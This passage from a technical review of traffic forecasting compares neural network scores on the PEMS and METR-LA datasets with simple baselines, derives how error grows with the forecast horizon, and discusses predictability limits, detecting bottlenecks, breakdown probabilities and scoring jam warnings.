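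The researchers' own model, GNN-Mean, has the lowest errors in this table, 9% to 14% below the linear model's. It is also simpler than the others. One linear layer turns a segment's last 12 readings into a single list of numbers, and graph layers then average the lists of connected segments. Other graph models keep a separate list for every time step, which takes far more memory. Only four existing models could be trained on the smaller city using a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. On the larger city, GNN-Mean trained in 1.5 hours and DCRNN in 7.5. A similar model that uses attention had errors within 2% of GNN-Mean's. Lengthening the attention model's input from one hour to six reduced its error by 2% to 3% for speed and by 1% or less for volume.

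Velikonivtsev and colleagues conclude that the road network's structure is important for accurate forecasts. Their experiment doesn't isolate its effect, though, because the only learned model without a graph is linear. Removing the links from GNN-Mean would give a network much like STID, and its score would show how much of the 9% to 14% comes from neighbouring streets.

This comparison also lacks a weekly average. The closest method repeats the reading from the same time last week, so its forecast includes all the noise in that reading. Averaging the 13 weeks of training data would remove most of that noise. If departures from the usual value were independent from week to week, the average's error would be about 27% lower than that method's, or roughly 1.9 for volume in the larger city, which is lower than every model's error in the table. The real error is probably higher, because the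 training data run from July to September and the test covers late October. The weekly average could still come close enough to the models to change the conclusion about volume.

### Small gains on reused test sets

For years, researchers have tested new models on the same few weeks of data from METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and PEMS04. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that this practice risks tuning models to those road networks instead of to traffic in general.

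Published improvements can be due to chance even if nobody cheats. Suppose researchers try 50 equally good variants of a model on PEMS04, and chance in training moves each variant's error by about 0.1 vehicles. On average, the best of the 50 will have an error about 0.22 lower than a typical one. If the researchers publish only that variant, they will report an improvement of 1.2% that doesn't exist. For comparison, the whole gain on PEMS04 from Graph WaveNet (18.80) to STAEformer (18.22) is 3%.

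Rerunning a published model can change its score enough to alter a comparison. *MORA* (2026), which introduces a method for correcting forecasts, lists both published errors and local reruns for six combinations of model, dataset and horizon on PEMS data, with forecasts 48 or 96 steps ahead. The rerun had the higher mean squared error in all six, by 6% to 32%. The largest gap was for the network iTransformer on PEMS08 at 96 steps, where the published error was 0.221 and the rerun's was 0.292. The new method also scored 0.221, which is 24% lower than the rerun's error but the same as the published one.

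Some recent gains are large enough to be credible despite these doubts. *ST-GFM* (2026), a graph model, has an hour-ahead MAE of 1.576 mph on PEMS-BAY, with a margin of ±0.006 across training runs. That is 3.3% below its closest rival, a gap about nine times the margin, and 24% below DCRNN's 2.07. Different teams' 12-step averages for DCRNN on PEMS-BAY (1.59 and 1.63) differ by less than 3%, so variation between reruns is unlikely to explain the 24% gap. On METR-LA, ST-GFM's hour-ahead MAE is 0.018 mph higher than that of another network, TITAN, but its margin is ±0.017, so the two are effectively tied.

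The margin accounts only for random variation between training runs, not for the choice of test days. Every model is tested on the same days, year after year. This makes *SIMBAD*'s average gains of about 3% over the best earlier models, on PEMS-BAY and on the San Diego part of LargeST, more doubtful. A model tuned to the quirks of one test period could gain as much. A second test on a later year of readings from the same sensors would show whether this had happened.

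## How accuracy falls with the horizon

Nearly every method in the previous section is less accurate an hour ahead than 15 minutes ahead, and the historical average is the main exception. A short derivation shows why the others get worse and roughly at what horizon one simple method becomes more accurate than another.

### Why errors grow

Let d(t) be the departure from the usual value at step t. Suppose departures have variance s², neighbouring ones have correlation r, and each depends on the past only through the one before it. Departures h steps apart then have correlation r^h. Three simple forecasts follow:

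- The historical average forecasts a departure of zero. Its error is d(t+h) itself, with variance s² at every horizon.
- Persistence assumes that the departure won't change. Its error is d(t) − d(t+h), with variance s² + s² − 2r^h s², or 2s²(1 − r^h).
- The damped departure shrinks the latest departure to r^h d(t). Its error variance is s²(1 − r^(2h)).

With r = 0.9 and five-minute steps, the typical errors as multiples of s are:

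| Horizon | r^h | Persistence | Historical average | Damped departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 15 minutes | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 30 minutes | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 60 minutes | 0.28 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 120 minutes | 0.08 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.00 |

Persistence becomes less accurate than the historical average once 2(1 − r^h) exceeds 1, or equivalently when r^h drops below 0.5. For r = 0.9, that takes 6.6 steps, or 33 minutes. The damped-departure forecast is never worse than either. In the running example, a departure of −20 vehicles at 7:00 shrinks to −10.6 by 7:30, so the forecast is 350 − 10.6, or about 339.

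Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, wrote that more than 30 years earlier meteorologists had described when the long-term average (climatology) beats persistence. They had also shown that a combination of the two beats both. He complained that this had hardly affected how they calculated skill. Using the combination as the baseline lowers the skill of many weather forecasts, just as using the historical average plus regression lowers the skill of neural networks that forecast traffic.

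The formula for persistence omits the change in the usual value over the forecast horizon. Persistence repeats the latest reading rather than the latest departure from the usual value, so its mean squared error also includes the square of that change. In the example, the usual value rises by 70 vehicles between 7:00 and 7:30, which adds 4,900. If s is 20 vehicles, the departures contribute only about 375.

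### Scores at 15, 30 and 60 minutes

The first five rows below come from Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues. The rest come from *ST-GFM*, which takes the other models' scores from their original papers. TITAN and T-Graphormer are attention-based networks. All figures are MAEs in mph.

| Model | METR-LA, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
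| ARIMA | 3.99 | 5.15 | 6.90 | 1.62 | 2.33 | 3.38 |
| Historical average plus regression | 3.28 | 3.68 | 4.02 | 1.54 | 1.91 | 2.22 |
| DCRNN (2017) | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 1.38 | 1.74 | 2.07 |
| Chronos-2 (2025) | 3.31 | 3.95 | 4.72 | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.95 |
| STAEformer (2023) | 2.65 | 2.97 | 3.34 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| T-Graphormer | 2.62 | 2.90 | 3.19 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| TITAN | 2.41 | 2.72 | 3.08 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.69 |
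| ST-GFM (2026) | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.58 |

The historical average plus regression is closely related to the damped departure, so it gives the fairest test of the derivation. Its 15-minute error, compared with the historical average's, implies r = 0.93 on PEMS-BAY and 0.85 on METR-LA. With those values, the formula predicts hour-ahead MAEs of 2.35 and 4.14 mph, compared with actual values of 2.22 and 4.02 mph. At 30 and 60 minutes, the predictions are all between 3% and 6% too high. The formula strictly applies to squared errors, and on PEMS-BAY it fits RMSE better, predicting 4.53 mph at an hour against an actual 4.45 mph. The small excess in MAE suggests that some departures, such as those on an unusually busy day, last longer than a single value of r allows.

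ARIMA follows the pattern derived for a method without a weekly cycle. Interpolation between its scores shows it falling behind the historical average after about 37 minutes on PEMS-BAY and 18 minutes on METR-LA. *A Global-Local Graph Attention Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes the same pattern in the other statistical methods, which beat the historical average at first but do worse at an hour. On METR-LA, ARIMA's hour-ahead error is 65% above the historical average's. Departures alone could make persistence at most 41% worse than the historical average, since its error levels off at √2 times s. The rest of the gap probably comes from the daily cycle and from the zeros that mark missing readings.

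### A doubt about the newest scores

*ST-GFM* also lists scores for persistence itself of 3.56, 4.15 and 5.15 mph on METR-LA, and 1.30, 1.65 and 2.17 mph on PEMS-BAY. At face value, persistence falls behind the historical average after 31 minutes on METR-LA, close to the 33 minutes for r = 0.9, and stays ahead of it for the whole hour on PEMS-BAY.

These errors look too low, however. At the twelfth step, copying the last hour gives the same forecast as persistence, and the STAEformer paper gives that forecast an MAE of 6.80 on METR-LA. Different handling of false zeros could explain the gap on METR-LA, but PEMS-BAY has almost no false zeros, and these scores would put persistence ahead of DCRNN there at 15 and 30 minutes.

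Averaging over every step up to the stated horizon would explain both oddities. DCRNN's 12-step average on PEMS-BAY is 23% below its error at one hour, and 5.15 is 24% below 6.80. If ST-GFM's own scores are also averages, its 1.58 should be compared with DCRNN's average of 1.59, and the 24% lead over DCRNN described in the previous section almost disappears. However, the same paper reports errors of 1.26, 1.56 and 1.81 for a retrained STAEformer on PEMS-BAY, close to that model's published single-step errors, which is evidence against averaging. Until someone reruns the code, ST-GFM's lead is best treated as unproven.

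The STAEformer row is a more reliable guide to progress. Its error is 4% to 5% lower than DCRNN's at 15 minutes and 7% to 9% lower at an hour. TITAN and T-Graphormer report hour-ahead errors 4% to 13% below STAEformer's. *SIMBAD*, from November 2026, has the lowest 30-minute error on PEMS-BAY in its own comparison (1.58), but on METR-LA it scores 3.18, slightly worse than DCRNN.

### Skill can rise or fall with the horizon

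DCRNN's skill at each horizon depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | METR-LA, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 31% | 39% | 48% | 15% | 25% | 39% |
| Historical average | 34% | 25% | 14% | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| Historical average plus regression | 16% | 14% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 7% |

DCRNN seems to become more useful at longer horizons when compared with ARIMA, while its skill relative to the historical average falls by more than half within the hour. Both results are correct, but the first mostly reflects how quickly ARIMA's accuracy declines. A claim that a model does best at long horizons needs a comparison with a baseline that has a weekly cycle.

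A learned model's lead over a good baseline can vanish as the horizon grows. On PeMSD7(M), a set of Californian traffic speeds that Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues also used, the graph model STGCN has a 9% lower error than the historical average plus regression at 15 minutes (2.25 mph against 2.48), but a 3% higher error at 45 minutes (3.57 against 3.45).

Some learned models keep or gain skill at longer horizons. On PEMS-BAY, STAEformer's skill over the same baseline is 15% at all three horizons, and Chronos-2's rises from 5% to 12%. Chronos-2's week of context helps more at an hour, when the latest readings are much less useful. On METR-LA, where Chronos-2 forecasts poorly for the reasons discussed earlier, its skill falls from −1% to −17%.

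### From one hour to a day

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, tested forecasts up to three hours ahead on the San Diego part of LargeST. Their model, ConFormer, is an attention network that adjusts its calculations to current conditions. Every learned model they compared also received accident reports, which changed ConFormer's average error very little. The persistence row below comes from Liu and colleagues, who used the same year of data and the same 15-minute steps. Errors are MAEs in vehicles.

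| Model | 45 minutes | 90 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 33.61 | 57.80 | 101.74 |
| LSTM | 19.03 | 25.84 | 37.63 |
| Graph WaveNet | 15.35 | 18.23 | 22.44 |
| STAEformer | 15.52 | 18.23 | 22.39 |
| STID | 15.14 | 17.63 | 21.02 |
| ConFormer | 14.52 | 16.82 | 20.18 |

Persistence's error triples between 45 minutes and three hours, because the usual flow changes a great deal in that time, while ConFormer's error rises by only 39%. The networks whose error grows least can learn something like a usual value for each sensor and time of day, and they rely on it more as the latest readings become less useful.

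STID uses no readings from neighbouring sensors, yet its error is lower than Graph WaveNet's by 1% at 45 minutes, 3% at 90 minutes and 6% at three hours. Part of that lead may come from STID's day-of-week input, but the lead shouldn't grow with the horizon unless neighbours' readings become less useful for longer forecasts.

ConFormer's lead over STID is 4% to 5%, about the size of the differences between reruns of the same model. For example, D²STGNN's 45-minute error is 14.85 in the LargeST paper and 15.58 in the ConFormer paper. Neither paper includes a weekly average as a baseline.

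Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues collected results for shared bicycles in New York that hint at what such a baseline would show. At one hour, the graph model 3DGCN had an error of 4.81 trips, compared with 5.97 for the historical average. At three hours, 3DGCN's error was 6.99, higher than the historical average's. The error of the historical average plus regression rose only from 5.10 to 5.56, and that of Chronos-2 stayed at about 4.8 throughout. Bicycle trips differ from motorway traffic, but both follow a strong weekly pattern.

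Some researchers who study general time series forecast the PEMS flow data further ahead. *MORA* gives each model eight hours of readings. On one PEMS dataset, the network TimeFilter had an MAE of 0.164 standard deviations for a one-hour forecast, 0.186 for two hours and about 0.225 for four. By the field's usual convention, each figure is an average over the whole forecast, so the error at the four-hour mark itself is higher. The error of DLinear, a simple linear model, rose much faster, from 0.219 for one hour to 0.290 for two.

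A day ahead is 288 steps, and for any plausible r the latest departure from the usual value no longer helps the forecast at that distance. The best forecast is then the usual value, corrected for things that change slowly or that people know in advance, such as the season, holidays, roadworks and the weather forecast. The longest forecasts in *MORA* cover eight hours, so none of these comparisons measures how much a network improves on a weekly average a full day ahead. The derivation suggests that the improvement would be small without inputs such as holidays and the weather forecast.

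### What the sensors have not yet recorded

A detector can count only the vehicles that have reached it. At 100 km/h, a car that will pass a given sensor in an hour is 100 km away, if it's on the motorway at all. Most commutes are much shorter, so many of the cars that will fill a road at 17:30 are still parked at 16:30. Detectors further down the road seldom give an hour's notice either, as the first section explained.

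Li, Knoop and van Lint (2022), in *Estimate the limit of predictability in short-term traffic forecasting*, name demand and route choice as the main things that sensors can't reconstruct. Drivers' behaviour adds randomness of its own, for example through lane changes. On the ring motorway around Rotterdam, they found three places where speeds at 17:30 were hardest to predict:

- An on-ramp from a busy part of the city, where nobody knows how many vehicles will join or when the ramp will fill up.
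- The exit of an underwater tunnel, a major bottleneck, where they suspect unstable driving.
- An off-ramp where stop-and-go waves tend to die out, so the length of a jam depends on how many drivers leave.

The sensors at these places work normally, but they don't provide information about drivers who are still on city streets or haven't yet decided which way to go.

Li, Knoop and van Lint, in *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states*, divide forecast uncertainty into the randomness of traffic itself and the uncertainty caused by a shortage of data. More years of the same readings reduce only the second kind. But some variation that seems random when a model receives only speeds would be predictable from a count of the cars queuing on the ramp, so adding a new source of data changes how much of the uncertainty counts as randomness.

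### Estimating the ceiling

Several researchers have tried to calculate how good a forecast can be, and most start from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) gives a general result for probability forecasts scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. At any horizon, no method can improve on the unconditional forecast by more than the information that the available data contain about the future value.

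For normally distributed departures, that limit is −½ ln(1 − r^(2h)). With r = 0.9, it is 0.38 at 15 minutes, 0.04 at an hour and 0.003 at two hours. The best possible forecast from one sensor's own past therefore assigns the true outcome about 46% more probability than the historical average does at 15 minutes, but only about 4% more at an hour. A forecaster with better data has a higher limit.

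An older approach divides speeds into classes and estimates the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting the next class. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews this approach, which uses Fano's inequality to convert entropy into that maximum. With five classes and an entropy of 0.8 bits, for example, the maximum is about 87%. Researchers have to estimate the entropy, so the upper bound is only as accurate as their estimate.

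*Predictability of road traffic and congestion in urban areas* (2014) applied this to taxi speeds on three ring roads in Beijing. With enough taxi records, traffic was highly predictable regardless of the length of the road segments or the width of the speed classes. It was least predictable at intermediate speeds, which makes sense because a road at a middling speed may be about to jam or clear. But a high hit rate for the next class is a poor guide to the error in mph an hour ahead. Li, Knoop and van Lint also object that such studies treat each sensor separately and assume that traffic behaves the same way at all hours.

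**A floor on the error.** Their own method produces a lower limit on the squared error. If H is the entropy of the future reading given the inputs, then:

mean squared error ≥ e^(2H) / (2πe)

For the normally distributed departures in the derivation, this limit is exactly s²(1 − r^(2h)), the error variance of the damped departure. If traffic behaved that way, no network using only one sensor's past could beat that simple forecast.

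Real traffic is more complicated, so the researchers estimated H from data collected on the Rotterdam ring over 233 working days in 2018. They calculated a separate limit for each time of day, pooling readings from within 20 minutes of that time across all the days. For speeds, they counted only readings from places close enough for a wave to arrive in time.

In one test, models used the previous 30 minutes of data to forecast the total number of vehicles on a ring road up to 20 minutes ahead. At about 17:30, the lowest achievable RMSE rose from 60 vehicles to as much as 160 as the horizon lengthened to 20 minutes. Under the simple derivation, the error can at most double when the horizon quadruples. The total for a whole ring road changes smoothly, so its recent trend probably gives an excellent forecast for five minutes ahead and a much poorer one for 20.

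The trained models came close to the limit but didn't beat it. An LSTM was the most accurate for the vehicle total, and STGCN was the most accurate of three models for speeds, ahead of DCRNN. On the link with the lowest average speed, STGCN's error was about 2 km/h above the limit in free-flowing traffic late in the evening, and the gap was wider at peak hours. The researchers argue that the error can fall by much less than this gap, because the limit assumes normally distributed errors and speeds aren't normally distributed.

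The models' apparent closeness to the limit may be misleading for three reasons. The researchers shuffled all the samples before dividing them into training and test sets. This is the leak described under splitting by date, and it makes models look closer to the limit than they would be on new days. They also smoothed the readings across space and time first, which probably made them easier to predict than a live feed. Each limit is based on roughly 2,300 overlapping samples, a small number for estimating the entropy of a forecast that depends on many earlier readings at once.

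The Californian scores suggest that the simplest version of the limit is too pessimistic. On PEMS-BAY, Chronos-2's RMSE is lower than that of the historical average plus regression by 4% at 15 minutes, 13% at 30 and 15% at an hour. If the damped departure were the best possible forecast, no model could beat that baseline by much. Chronos-2's extra context and the readings from other sensors must contain useful information that 12 departures from one sensor don't.

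Li, Knoop and van Lint conclude that accurate forecasts further ahead are theoretically impossible in the most uncertain conditions without more data. They would add detectors, flow counts or speeds from the adjoining city streets, starting with the three difficult places on the ring rather than all 38 of its ramps.

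## Predicting when and where a jam will form

On the Rotterdam ring, speeds were hardest to predict where jams form or die out. Operators at such places often want to know whether a jam will start, where, and how soon. Average speed error is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts this, since a model can miss every jam and still score well.

### Finding bottlenecks in detector data

Motorway jams start at bottlenecks, so a forecaster can answer much of the "where" from past data. Chen, Skabardonis and Varaiya published a method for this in 2004. Varaiya (2008), in *Causes of Freeway Productivity Decline and the Opportunities for Gain*, sets out its four steps:

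1. For each five-minute interval, take two detectors less than 2 miles apart. A bottleneck is active between them if the upstream speed is below 40 mph, the downstream speed is more than 20 mph higher, and speed rises from each detector to the next along the way.
2. Call the bottleneck sustained if it is active in at least five of every seven consecutive intervals.
3. Count the unbroken run of segments upstream with speeds below 40 mph as its queue. The delay on each segment is length × vehicles × (1/speed − 1/60), because 60 mph is the free-flow speed.
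4. Rank the bottlenecks by how often they occur and how much delay they cause.

The printed formula for the rising-speed condition has the opposite sign, which would require traffic to slow down as it leaves the jam, so it must be a misprint. The researchers chose the thresholds from experience in Los Angeles, where speed falls rapidly from 60 mph to below 40 when a bottleneck becomes active. The 2-mile limit lets the method detect places where speed changes only a little between neighboring detectors.

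Suppose five detectors report these speeds at 7:00, with traffic heading towards the higher mileposts:

| Milepost | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 58 | 24 | 30 | 52 | 62 |

The detectors at mileposts 10.6 and 11.2 are 0.6 miles apart. At 7:00, the upstream speed is 30 mph and the downstream speed is 22 mph higher, so a bottleneck is active between them. If the conditions also hold at 7:05, 7:15, 7:20 and 7:30, but not at 7:10 or 7:25, they hold in five of seven intervals, and the method treats the whole period as one jam. The queue covers the segments at 10.0 and 10.6 but does not reach 9.4. If each segment is 0.6 miles long and 400 vehicles cross it in five minutes, the delay relative to travel at 60 mph is 0.6 × 400 × (1/24 − 1/60), or 6 vehicle-hours, on the first segment, where traffic moves at 24 mph, and 4 vehicle-hours on the second, where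 it moves at 30 mph.

The researchers applied the method to 270 miles of freeway in San Diego over 64 workdays. They found 1,733 sustained bottlenecks at 160 locations, which caused 64% of all delay on those roads. The ten worst locations caused 61% of the bottleneck delay, or about 39% of all delay. The average location had about 11 jams in the 64 days, so for most locations even a good map of bottlenecks is a weak forecast of whether a jam will form on a particular morning.

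The method needs at least 25 minutes of slow traffic to confirm a bottleneck, so it can be used to study past jams but not to give live warnings. It can distinguish a crash from a badly designed merge only by how often the jam comes back. Caltrans' *Bottleneck Mapping* similarly describes the algorithm in PeMS as a search for a persistent and significant speed difference between two locations.

Where a road has no loop detectors, analysts can use GPS speeds from vehicles. The simplest method applies the same test to neighbouring road segments instead of neighbouring detectors. Another fits all the speeds on one segment with two overlapping normal distributions, one for free-flowing traffic and one for congestion. This suits motorways because their traffic tends to be in one state or the other. According to Varaiya, drivers on Interstate 10 in Los Angeles on one day in 2004 spent 65% of their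 time at an average of 60 mph and 35% at an average of 30 mph. If nearly all of a segment's rush-hour speeds fall in the slow group, it is reliably slow, and a forecaster can predict its jam from the calendar. A forecast of the day's jam is most useful on unreliable segments, which are slow on some mornings and free-flowing on others. On city streets, either test would mistake every red light for a jam, so the thresholds would have to change.

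### The chance of a breakdown

Knowing where a bottleneck is and how much traffic is approaching it isn't enough to predict when traffic will break down. Mikolasek (2025), in *Stochastic highway capacity*, studied roadworks on the Czech D5 motorway, where two lanes narrowed to one. A detector about 100 metres before the lane drop recorded 52 breakdowns in 19 days. A breakdown meant that the average speed over three minutes fell below 40 km/h. Breakdowns happened at flows ranging from 1,120 to 2,240 cars an hour, with each vehicle longer than 9 metres counted as two cars.

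Mikolasek fitted a curve for the probability that traffic breaks down in the next minute, given the flow I over the last three minutes:

F(I) = 1 − exp[−(I/146.42)^6.75]

If the flow stays constant for T minutes, the probability of a breakdown in that time is 1 − [1 − F(I)]^T. The table gives the flows as hourly rates.

| Flow (cars/h) | Next minute | Within 15 min | Within 30 min | Within 60 min |
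|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 1,340 | 0.5% | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| 1,480 | 1% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 1,640 | 2% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 1,890 | 5% | 54% | 79% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 10% | 79% | 96% | over 99% |

At 1,480 cars an hour, half of all breakdowns would come within 69 minutes. One in ten would come within about 10 minutes, and one in ten would take nearly four hours or longer. Even a forecaster who knew the curve and the flow exactly could give only the probability that a jam would form by a given time. Other measurements, such as the number of lorries or the gaps between vehicles, might narrow that range.

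Older curves need some caution. *Modeling Reliability in Freeway Networks* (Wu and Geistefeldt, 2014) describes the usual approach, which borrows a method from the study of lifetimes. That method counts a patient who dies at 80 as having survived the risks of being 60. Mikolasek points out that traffic doesn't age, so a reading of 100 cars in three minutes is no evidence about what would have happened at 60 cars. On the Czech data, the old method assumed that 6,445 readings were exposed to the risk at flows of 56 to 59 cars, when only 1,159 were. A related formula with the same flaw gives a breakdown probability of 21% per minute at the highest flow in the table, about twice the corrected figure, and gives too low a probability in light traffic.

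That flaw doesn't affect Wu and Geistefeldt's idea for longer roads. The chance that a road stays clear is the product of the chances that each of its bottlenecks stays clear, provided they are far enough apart to be independent. If two bottlenecks each have a 26% chance of breaking down in the next half hour, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.74², or 45%. A forecast of a jam somewhere on the road is therefore much more likely to be right than a forecast of a jam at a particular merge.

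A site also needs many recorded breakdowns before its curve is reliable. Mikolasek (2026), in *Reliability of stochastic capacity estimates*, generated 360 artificial sets of measurements from known curves and tried to recover those curves. According to the regression he fitted, the average error in the estimated probability is about 16% with 50 breakdowns, 11% with 100 and 6% with 200. He recommends at least 50, and preferably 100 to 200. The Czech roadworks barely reach the minimum. At an average San Diego bottleneck, which had 11 jams in 64 workdays, recording 50 would take more than a year.

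### Why speed forecasts fall late

These odds explain much of the behaviour of networks trained on average error. Suppose the road in the earlier example runs at 62 mph when clear and 20 mph when jammed, and that a jam lasts beyond the end of the forecast. Training on absolute error pushes forecasts towards the median, so at 1,480 cars an hour the network would forecast a clear road at every horizon up to an hour. Training on squared error pushes them towards the mean, so the 30-minute forecast would fall from 61 mph to 56, 51 and then 43 as the flow rises through the first four rows of the table. The real speed stays near 62 mph and then collapses within minutes.

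Yin and colleagues show a PEMS08 sensor where speed fell from above 62 mph to below 33 mph between 7:00 and 7:40. A network that used only past speeds produced 15-minute forecasts that stayed more than 6 mph too high until 9:00 and 30-minute forecasts that stayed more than 10 mph too high until 9:20.

Their own system, DeCo, did better. It trains separate networks for flow, occupancy and speed, then uses a small extra network to correct each forecast using the recent readings and forecasts of all three. Its 15-minute forecasts were within 3 mph of the true speed from 7:50, and its 30-minute forecasts were within 5 mph from 8:10. But it made the first of these forecasts at 7:35 and 7:40, when the sensor had already recorded most or all of the collapse. DeCo adjusted to the jam quickly, which is useful, but this case is not evidence that it predicted the jam before it began.

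Occupancy gives some warning of a jam. As a road fills up, occupancy rises while speed barely changes, so speed alone looks normal until the breakdown. At the PEMS08 sensor, occupancy went from 5% to 16% over the same 40 minutes.

### Errors at onset, in congestion and in recovery

To measure this across all sensors, Yin and colleagues sorted every forecast by what the road did. They called a sensor congested if its speed was among the lowest 5% of the dataset's training readings and its occupancy among the highest 5%. A forecast then belongs to one of four groups:

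| Group | Congested at the last reading | Congested at the forecast time |
|---|---|---|
| Free flow | No | No |
| Onset | No | Yes |
| Congestion | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery | Yes | No |

The researchers repeated the analysis with looser definitions of congestion and compared the correcting network with a version of the same size that received only speed. Including flow and occupancy as inputs lowered the speed error in all four groups on all four PEMS flow datasets. At the onset of congestion, the reduction averaged 3.0% to 3.6%, depending on the definition of congestion. PEMS04 and PEMS08 already came with speed and occupancy, and the researchers added both to PEMS03 and PEMS07.

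The gains over the uncorrected speed forecasts were largest inside congestion, at 8% to 12%. Forecasting is easier there because the jam is already in the input. At onset, the speed-only correction made forecasts worse on two of the four datasets. In tests by Wang and colleagues, pre-trained models had errors of about 11 mph in transitions, so a reduction of about 3% would still leave onset as the weakest part of the forecast.

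Kralj and colleagues trained the graph model STGCN on PEMS-BAY data that arrived in sequence, with the sensors divided among seven local computers. The table gives the share of sudden speed changes (at least 20 mph within an hour) that the model forecast to within 10 mph.

| Horizon | Computers share neighbouring readings | No sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 57% | 56% |
| 30 minutes | 46% | 44% |
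| 60 minutes | 34% | 29% |

For forecasts an hour ahead, sharing readings between computers raised the score by 5 points but lowered the mean absolute error (MAE) only from 2.78 to 2.70 mph. This average again reflects little of the benefit of links between sensors.

Catching a third of changes an hour ahead is less impressive than it sounds, because the score counts recoveries as well as jams, and a jam that clears at its usual time is often easy to predict. The rule also counts a long jam twice. It ignores a sensor for half an hour after each event but compares the speed with the whole previous hour, so a road that is still jammed after the pause triggers a second event. A 15-minute forecast made well into a jam should predict that second event correctly. However, the model's MAE at an hour is 2.70 mph, well above DCRNN's 2.07, so a stronger model might catch more changes.

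### Jam warnings

Many researchers score yes-or-no warnings with F1, which combines hits, misses and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

In the earlier example with 40 hits, 10 misses and 60 false alarms, F1 is 80/150, or 53%.

Yin and colleagues turned their forecasts into warnings by applying the congestion rule to the predicted speed and occupancy. A warning counts only if the sensor is clear when the system issues it. They tested horizons of 15, 30 and 60 minutes on PEMS04 and PEMS08, this time calling a sensor congested if its speed was in the lowest fifth of readings and its occupancy in the highest fifth. DeCo's F1 was 1.5 to 6.8 points above the best of nine other models. In the example, cutting false alarms from 60 to 56 would raise F1 by 1.5 points, and cutting them to 43 would raise it by 6.8. The real improvement could equally come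 from more hits, because F1 combines hits and false alarms, so an operator who minds false alarms more than misses would need separate figures for each.

*Research on Expressway Congestion Warning Technology Based on YOLOv11-DIoU and GRU-Attention* (2025) reports warnings 10 minutes before congestion, accurate to within a minute, but the evidence is limited. The test covered three jams, and the number of successful warnings doesn't show how often the system would give a warning on a quiet day. The traffic readings behind the warnings are also hard to believe. A density of about 11 vehicles per kilometre at 99 km/h is light traffic, around 1,050 vehicles an hour in a lane, yet the same table gives a flow of 5 vehicles a second, which is 18,000 an hour.

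*Prediction is Better than Detection* (2026) simulates drones that patrol 2 to 10 junctions and look for differences in density that come before a jam. The drones predicted at most 55% of jams. They did best in light traffic, where jams build up slowly enough for a drone to return in time. Jams form with the least notice in heavy traffic, where an operator most needs the warning.

### Warning at the usual hour

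All of these systems should have to outperform a rule that uses only the calendar. Suppose a merge jams on 45 of 64 workdays, and on 36 of those days the jam starts between 7:00 and 7:30. A rule that warns of a jam in that half hour every workday has a hit rate of 36/45, or 80%. Of its 64 warnings, 28 (44%) are false, and its F1 is 66%. The rule needs no live data, and operators can have the warning the night before.

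At a bottleneck with 11 jams in 64 days, a rule that warned of a jam every workday would be wrong about five times in six, even if it always picked the right hour. A learned model has more room to improve on such a rule there, but it has few jams to learn from.

None of the three warning studies above includes this baseline. The closest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who separated recurrent jams from the rest. They classed a five-minute slot at a sensor as recurrent on weekdays if the training data showed congestion in that slot on at least half of all weekdays, and they treated weekends the same way. The correcting network raised F1 by about one point in recurrent slots and one to two points in the others, so the gain does not come only from learning rush-hour patterns better. However, they measured this gain against the same forecasts without correction, so it remains unclear how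 far either version beats the calendar baseline.

Acting on a warning can also make it count as a false alarm, because the action may prevent the jam. At the Czech roadworks, variable speed limits that slowed approaching traffic lowered the chance of a breakdown at a given flow by 40% to 50%. A fair test has to issue the warnings without acting on them, or compare days with and without action.

### Giving jams more weight in training

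The most direct remedy for late forecasts is to make errors in jams count more during training. *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction* (2026) uses a simple version of this to fill in speeds between detectors, not to forecast them. It multiplies each squared error by w if the true speed is at or below a threshold, and by 1 otherwise. *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control* (2025) puts a similar extra weight on rare spikes in congestion when training a model to forecast ranges.

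Suppose the chance of a jam is p and the absolute error is multiplied by w when a jam occurs. In the 62-or-20 mph example, forecasting a clear road has an expected weighted error of p × w × 42 mph, and forecasting a jam has an expected error of (1 − p) × 42 mph. Forecasting a jam therefore gives the lower expected error when p is above 1/(1 + w), which is 25% with w = 3 and 50% without weighting. At the Czech lane drop, a weight of 3 would make the 30-minute forecast switch to a jam at about 1,480 cars an hour instead of about 1,700.

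The earlier switch raises plain MAE, even for a perfect model. When the chance of a jam is 26%, forecasting one gives an average error of 31 mph, compared with 11 mph for forecasting a clear road. The extra error occurs in the uncertain moments before possible jams, and quiet hours are unaffected.

Real neural networks can lose accuracy in ordinary conditions too. *Mind the Long Tail* (2026) tested several such loss functions on delays in business processes, which also have rare, large values, and averaged the results over five training runs. Training with one of them, SERA, gave much larger errors on common cases and significantly worse results overall, while two other weighted loss functions ranked best. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the loss function, and a traffic forecaster would have to measure it by scoring free flow and congestion separately.

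### Forecasting the state of the road

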